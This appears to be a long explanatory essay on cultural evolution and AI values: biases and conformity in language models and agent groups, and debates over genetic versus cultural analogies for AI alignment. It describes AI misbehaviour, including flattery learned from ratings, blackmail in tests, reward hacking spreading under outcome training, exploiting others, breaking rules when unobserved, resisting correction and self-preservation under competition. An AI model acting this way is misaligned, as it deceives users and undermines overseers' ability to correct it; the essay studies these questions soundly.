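Language models also favour some of the content that people favour. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2025) summarises five preregistered experiments, first published in 2023, on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran the model through transmission chains with stories from earlier studies of people. Like the human participants, it favoured content that was negative, social, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically impossible.

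Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that such content is common in the training text. That is plausible, because people pass on threatening stories more readily and so write more of them down. But the experiments did not vary the training text, so they can't confirm it.

Summarising a text is a transmission chain with one link, and it can change the values the text expresses. In 2021, before OpenAI had done much post-training on GPT-3, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), they report that its summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and an appeal by Angela Merkel for humanitarian treatment of refugees as a case for immigration control. United Nations documents changed less, perhaps because committees had already worded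 them for readers everywhere.

These changes resemble cultural attraction, in which many retellings drift in the same direction. The researchers attribute the direction to training text that was more than 93% English and came largely from American sources. But they chose the texts and judged the summaries by hand, and the original model no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the test on it. More recent work, including *Lost Before Translation* (2026), examines what survives when AI systems pass messages to one another.

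### Conventions among agents

An AI agent is a model that acts in an environment rather than only answering questions. Agents that interact repeatedly can settle on shared conventions with nobody in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of agents play a naming game, in which players try to match one another's choice of name. The groups reached a common name, and for some pairs of names it was the same one every time. Groups choosing between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, and those choosing between X and Y always settled on X. Groups choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

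De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority when neither option is better. They found that this strength depends on the model, and that beyond a certain group size it is too weak for the group to agree. Some of the most capable models could coordinate in groups larger than people usually manage, and the version published in a journal in 2026 reported groups of more than a thousand agents.

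An agent may follow others because they probably know better, or because the situation calls for fitting in. Psychologists call these informational and normative conformity. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two with a vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that four colleagues preferred the other. Some prompts described each person's vote as visible to everyone, and others described the ballot as anonymous.

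Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote was public, although a public vote doesn't make a banana a better choice. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to publicity but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would affect its later evaluation. Five of the six also conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room's walls and lighting, which was a reason to think the colleagues were better informed. Only the smallest Llama model reacted to none of these changes. The experiment shows that a sentence about being watched can change a model's choice, but it doesn't show why. A model may have learned from human stories that people in such meetings go along with the group.

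### Copying in proportion on a public wiki

In June 2026, thousands of AI agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent ran for about an hour and had no memory of earlier runs. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the complete edit record to compare what each agent wrote with what it could have seen just before.

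Their clearest results concern 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, the probability that a newcomer writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

μ_A is the minimum probability that an agent writes A, reached when it sees only B, and μ_B is the minimum probability that it writes B, reached when it sees only A. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues interpret these minimums as the agent's own habit.

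| Kind of form | Example | Average of μ_A + μ_B |
|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | R4 or #4 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | CONFIRMED or confirmed | 0.28 |

The floors are lowest for coined names, since an agent is unlikely to produce a newly invented label that it hasn't seen.

The share of A stops changing, on average, when newcomers write A exactly as often as it already appears. Setting P(A) equal to ρ gives

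ρ = μ_A + ρ − (μ_A + μ_B)ρ

(μ_A + μ_B)ρ = μ_A

ρ = μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B)

This is the resting point a/(a + b) of the attraction model, with the two floors replacing the two switching rates. If the floors are 0.06 and 0.03, A settles at 67% whatever its initial share.

The table assumes that the first note on a page uses A and that the two floors are equal, so the resting point is 50%. A page may take a very long time to reach it, because old notes stay visible and each new one changes the shares only slightly.

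| Uses so far on the page | Expected share of A, coined name (floors sum to 0.09) | Expected share of A, typographic habit (floors sum to 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | 84% | 65% |

The task pages averaged fewer than six edits, so most must have changed little from what their first writers wrote. This explains why each page was consistent but differed from the others. When the page and the latest notes elsewhere on the wiki favoured opposite forms, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes first can therefore steer such a population without access to the models.

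Usernames followed a similar rule. The 1,201 agents in the main analysis built their names from 256 distinct pieces, such as Scout and Helper. A neutral model, in which newcomers copied pieces from the last 30 names and invented a new piece 7% of the time, produced 252 distinct pieces. The model's most common piece appeared 477 times, compared with 432 for the agents' most common piece. Researchers have explained the popularity of baby names with the same kind of model.

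The wiki did not log what agents read, so the study shows only that the visible text predicted what they wrote. One username does not always represent one agent. The near-proportional copying differs from the majority-following that researchers have measured in the laboratory, perhaps because they asked agents to choose between options in a group, while nobody asked the agents on the wiki to agree on anything.

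### Copying a convention and holding a value

An agent that wrote "R4" took up a convention without acquiring a value. The form was on the page, and the exchange didn't change the model's parameters, so another copy of the same model on a different page would write "#4". The floors, by contrast, come from training, so every copy of the model has them, whatever page it is on. A value should also appear across many questions, including new ones, and persist when the surrounding text stops supporting it.

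By this standard, going along with its community does not show that a model holds the community's norm. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) had three models play a game in which two players each gain $3 if at least one of them does a job. The job costs $1.50, which they split if both do it. If the partner does the job with probability x, doing it yourself earns $(1.50 + 0.75x) on average and leaving it to the partner earns $3x, so leaving it earns more once x exceeds two-thirds.

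The prompt also gave the share of the community that thought doing the job was good. As that share rose, the models generally became less willing to do it, as if they were using the community's morals to predict whom they could exploit. When the prompt added that the user cared about conformity and consistency as well as money, willingness generally rose with the community's approval, which then served as a reason to comply.

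Pressure can also reveal differences between models that give the same answers. Liu and colleagues told their partisan models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had leaned that way since the first stage switched 14% of their Democratic answers, while those that had started out neutral switched 39%.

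Copying can lead to bad conduct even when no agent has bad values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports that conformity can lead a group of agents to positions that each would reject on its own. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this problem.

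## Genetic or cultural evolution as the model for AI values

Developers cannot yet test the more capable models they expect to build, so many people who write about AI safety reason by analogy with evolution to judge how those models might behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the analogy with genetic evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Several critics think that a model acquires values more the way a person does, by learning from experience and from other people.

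### The genetic analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. This did not give humans an overriding desire to spread their genes. It gave them drives that usually led to reproduction at the time, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex.
3. With new technology, people began to satisfy those drives in ways that do nothing for reproduction, such as eating artificial sweeteners and using contraception.
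4. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because it strengthens whatever inside the model produces good scores, and developers don't choose what that is.
5. Training an AI for a goal therefore need not produce an AI that pursues the goal, and the difference may appear only when the AI becomes more capable or has new options.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains the second step with squirrels. A squirrel stores nuts because it has an urge to, probably without knowing that food will run out in winter. A squirrel that planned ahead might do better, since studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But planning takes a brain that understands winter, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters without such a brain.

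Another of the book's online supplements describes a hypothetical AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI could choose its own surroundings.

Their main present-day example is flattery. People who rated chatbots' answers often rewarded it, and those ratings can't distinguish a model that helps people from one that does whatever makes people say it helped.

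As evidence that humans don't pursue reproduction above all else, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few people rushed to donate when sperm and egg banks opened. They also ran an online poll in which a strange being offers, for $1, to cause a million children to be born next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 51% of more than 1,500 respondents accepted, but only 30% did when the price was $10,000. Because a child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, the offer is genetically equivalent to having 1,000,000 / 23, or about 43,000, children, twice the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares give. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, because some people may have distrusted the being and others may have accepted in the hope of making the children healthier.

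Soares proposes a harsher test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asks whether you would agree to be killed now if something made of your atoms then devoted itself to spreading your genes. Anyone who cared only about genetic success should accept.

### Breeders and learners

Critics seldom deny that people want things other than descendants, but they dispute what this implies about training AI. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target. His example is someone who breeds moths for pale wings. The breeder might keep 90% of the copies of a gene for pale wings and 65% of the copies of the dark version. These percentages give the relative fitness of the two versions, but the breeder was selecting for wing colour rather than fitness.

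The traits that natural selection favours change with the environment. Dark moths became common in England when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, and pale moths became common again when the air cleared. Sotala thinks selection favoured enjoying sex, wanting children and looking after them, and never gave humans one constant goal that they could later abandon. People still do those three things, and they limited family size long before modern contraception. On this view, an AI that developers consistently train for one goal might keep to it better than people kept to reproduction.

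Sotala accepts a weaker form of the argument, in which training finds a simple mechanism that fits the training data but may behave differently in other situations. The last two steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument require little more than this weaker form. Developers also change what they reward between pretraining and the stages of post-training, so an AI's target is less constant than Sotala's contrast implies.

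According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to improve its score. Breeders, like developers, decide what to reward, look at the results and correct their course. Similarly, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought in 2022 that humans carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least up to present human levels of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that developers don't know what mechanisms they are producing, but neither did the people who bred tame dogs before anyone knew about genes. The breeding analogy is weaker for AI more capable than its developers, because no breeder has had to judge animals that could understand the test and fake the result.

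In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn and what this implies for AI, objects to a different part of the comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He distinguishes a program that plays a game from the learning algorithm that improves the program. Evolution shaped the brain, which itself learns, so it influenced what people think and want indirectly.

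Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, uses this difference to argue that learning within a lifetime is a better model than evolution. Genes build a brain and determine what it finds rewarding, and each person's values then develop through experience, whereas training directly adjusts the network that produces the answers. Pope adds that none of our distant ancestors had the idea of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured people who valued it more. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty before post-training begins, so its developers have a concept to build on, while squirrels had to acquire their urges before they could understand anything.

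Having the concept may not be enough, though. Some chatbots learned to flatter from ratings, even though their training text included plenty about honest advice.

Pope also objects to treating modern life as a test of what evolution taught our ancestors. A person born today learns from scratch in modern surroundings, so ancient and modern people are like two copies of a model trained on different data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that this is not reassuring. If values depend so heavily on training data and conditions, then each new and more capable AI, trained on new data in new ways, may also have different values.

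### Culture and the human rise in ability

The two also disagree about what Soares called the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI rapidly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Those who expect it cite how quickly human abilities outgrew anything evolution had produced before.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates per second for 20 years, or about 1.26 billion in all. In an animal without culture, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, and the species keeps only one small genetic change per generation. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, each generation adds the equivalent of about 126,000 updates. Pope concludes that the jump came from removing a bottleneck on passing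 on knowledge, and that AI developers have no such bottleneck because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than billions of learners whose knowledge they then delete.

Mowshowitz replies that the human case must still count as evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years and people had consciously worked to spread their genes, he argues, everyone would have found this reassuring about AI. Pope's answer is that culture made a jump almost inevitable whether or not intelligent systems in general tend to jump. Both positions fit Bayes' rule, under which the evidence multiplies the odds of such a general tendency by

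P(human jump | general tendency) / P(human jump | no general tendency)

If a jump was almost certain with or without a general tendency, the evidence changes almost nothing. If it was almost certain with the tendency but had only a 50% chance without it, the evidence doubles the odds that the tendency exists, and someone who began with a 10% belief in it should move to about 18%. So the dispute depends on how well we understand the human case.

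The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks we don't understand the rise of humans well enough. Many animals already pass on what they learn, and monkeys have neurons that fire both when they act and when they see another monkey do the same thing. Much of what copying requires therefore probably existed long before humans rose. He suggests that the rise may instead have begun when cultural variants started to spread faster than they died out. This would have started a second evolutionary search, which produced fire, language and trade. If something like this happened, a small discovery could also set off a jump in AI.

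The experiments in which chimpanzees and bumblebees learned skills from trained demonstrators support part of Kulveit's objection, since they show that animals can transmit skills they would not invent alone. But Pope may still be right that humans transmit far more, especially through language.

Pope himself names two ways AI could improve very quickly, by doing AI research and by seeking out new training data. He considers the second riskier, because models that repeatedly learn from their own output could drift away from human values. Mowshowitz compares these processes to people working out how to teach and writing lessons for their children, the cultural processes that Pope credits with the jump in human abilities. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

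### The cultural analogy

In the genetic analogy, developers are like natural selection and the model is like an evolved animal. The cultural analogy treats the model more like a newcomer who picks up a community's ways.

| In human evolution | In AI, on the genetic analogy | In AI, on the cultural analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | The model's parameters | The network's design and learning algorithm, which exist before it learns anything |
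| Learners | The finished model, if it learns from its surroundings | The model during training, and agents that read one another's notes |
| Teachers | None, since a score does not explain anything | Authors of the training text, people who write sample answers, and other models |
| Norms | Whatever behaviour scores well | Rules and values in the text and in developers' written principles |
| Enforcement | Training weakens whatever scores badly | Raters reject answers, and developers monitor, retrain or withdraw a model |

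The correspondences are loose. For example, a model's parameters are like genes in that an outside process adjusts them based on results, but they are also like the connections in a brain in that they store what the model has learned.

If the cultural analogy is right, models should take on the values of the people who wrote their training text, reproduce human biases and carry early lessons into new situations. The evidence on today's models fits all three predictions. Talkie's moral judgements matched those in its old texts, and GPT-3 showed the same biases as people when it retold stories. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, what models learned from invented documents about well-behaved AI carried over to new situations.

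The genetic analogy predicts that a model will acquire substitutes for what its developers intended, and that these will show up in unusual situations. Flattery fits this prediction, but it also fits the cultural analogy, because children learn to please their teachers. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models are helpful to most users most of the time, and point to unusual cases, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in tests. But a model could also learn blackmail from the many stories in which a threatened character turns to it, so this example doesn't favour either analogy.

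The genetic analogy's most important prediction is about AI systems more capable than people, so tests of present models can't settle it. The reasoning behind it also applies beyond AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if past selection tells us little about what a mind will want in new conditions, the same should be true of our own descendants, whose culture and technology will also change.

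The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but shares their alarm at having to try it. On his argument, the choice between genetic and cultural evolution as the model matters less, because a safe AI would not need to want what people want.

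Yudkowsky and Soares answer the cultural analogy in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They agree that culture shaped human values, and believe, for example, that the Christian idea that God made all people equal was important in ending slavery and spread partly because Christians felt obliged to convert foreigners. But they argue that such ideas had these effects only because of the kind of brain that received them. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have diverged further from ours each time. They conclude that raising an AI like a child won't make it a good citizen.

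They think empathy, for instance, arose because early humans predicted other people by using their own similar brains as a model. When we see someone drop a rock on a toe, we wince because we are partly imagining our own pain. A language model has no body or similar brain to start from, so it must learn about human pain from the outside. This is a serious objection to comparing a model to a child, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that models absorb values from text, because human brains shaped everything in that text.

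### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes a part of the brain's reward system that a model might lack, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone pays attention to us and seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It also responds when we only imagine what a friend or hero would think. This would explain why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching, which is the kind of internalization that psychologists look for in children.

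Ordinary rewards have a different effect. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever she sees a robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rule, and so to break it when she can't see. People's rewards depend partly on their own thoughts, which are much harder to hide from.

Approval Reward would also make people unusually open to being taught. Someone who wants only to cure cancer has a reason to resist any change to that desire, because they might then stop working on the cure. Most people care what those they admire think of their desires, so they accept that a good upbringing or a persuasive friend may change those desires. Without this openness, an AI might learn a community's norms and still resist correction.

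Punishment is harder to explain through approval. In a group where nobody yet punishes rule-breakers, punishing one would win no approval. Byrnes suggests that people first became angry with those who made life worse for them, and that observers then learned to treat anger at an offence as a sign of what the angry person valued, so punishing could earn approval. This resembles the proposal that punishers gain a reputation for being trustworthy.

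Byrnes expects different kinds of AI to differ in whether they have anything like Approval Reward:

- Language models imitate people who have it, so they show some of its typical behaviour.
- Agents that learn mainly from rewards would lack it unless programmers deliberately built it in, and nobody yet knows how.
- An ideal agent that only maximises some fixed goal could not have it at all, as far as he can tell.

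He takes no position on whether imitation in language models would persist as they become more capable, because he doesn't expect AGI to come from language models. No one has yet identified the brain cells that his theory assumes. He and others cite people with sociopathy as evidence that growing up in a culture is not enough to make someone hold its values, since some of them seem to know their society's norms well without caring about them.

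### Training on results

The cultural analogy fits pretraining best, because in pretraining a model learns only to reproduce what people wrote. Much of the later training rewards results, such as code that passes an automatic check, regardless of how a person would do the task.

Suppose a model has learned from human examples to solve a task honestly in 99% of attempts and to trick the check in 1%. Honest attempts pass half the time, and tricks always pass. If developers train the model to reproduce only its successful attempts, the odds of a trick double in each round, just as the odds of the lactase variant grew by a fixed factor in each generation. Tricks make up 24% of attempts after five rounds and 91% after ten. If inspectors catch and discard half of the tricks, tricks pass no more often than honest attempts, and their share stays at 1%.

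Nobody in this example intends to teach cheating, and the model's initial examples were almost all honest. This kind of training is therefore closer to the genetic analogy, although the model begins with habits it learned from people. How much of those habits remains should depend on how long developers train the model on results and how carefully they inspect its attempts.

A model could also describe a value accurately without holding it, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. The models that Klingborg and colleagues tested seemed to use what they knew of a community's morals to exploit its members. Good answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence that a model holds the values it describes. A better test would remove the outside reasons for compliance one at a time, as researchers do with people. This is harder with a model that recognises tests, because it may act as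 if it is being watched even when told it isn't.

Even if a model absorbed human values completely, the result could be bad. Parents who bound their daughters' feet were following the norms of their community, and the Turkana forbid raids on other Turkana but approve of raids on neighbouring groups. A model that learned from such communities would learn these norms too. Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so a strictly enforced rule for AI systems need not be a good one.

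### Libraries, courts and competition

Some researchers reject the idea that models are learners in a culture. In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are a cultural and social technology. They compared these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also help people use information that others have gathered. When a library holds books for and against slavery, people ask who chose the books and who can read them, not which side the library is on. This view works well for a model that summarises documents on request, but less well for agents that act unattended, because their tendencies matter even if they have no values in the human sense.

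The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield puts more weight on institutions than on what any individual has absorbed. In 2019 she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared an AI's instructions to an employment contract, which can never cover everything. A worker paid to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because norms and laws fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. On this view, developers need to build AI systems that can find out a community's rules, along with institutions that enforce those rules on AI.

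In 2022 Raphael Köster, Hadfield and colleagues tested enforcement with simulated agents that foraged for berries, including one kind that made them ill only later. The agents avoided this berry better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. Such agents may obey only because others punish them, so the approach works only if someone can detect offences. Strong institutions may also lead parents to teach their children less about following rules, which Lowes and colleagues argue happened among the Kuba because the courts made such teaching less necessary.

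In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Darwin's theory to competition between AI systems. Companies keep and copy the systems that do best, so he expects selection to favour systems that preserve themselves and gather resources, whatever their developers intend. Flattery could spread in a similar way. If users prefer chatbots that flatter them, those chatbots will gain customers and competitors will copy them, even if no company set out to build a flattering chatbot.

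Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that selection becomes less like natural selection the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose owners favoured docility over the aggression that is often an advantage in the wild. Market competition need not favour selfish systems either, if buyers want obedient ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing with one another, could gravely endanger human societies.
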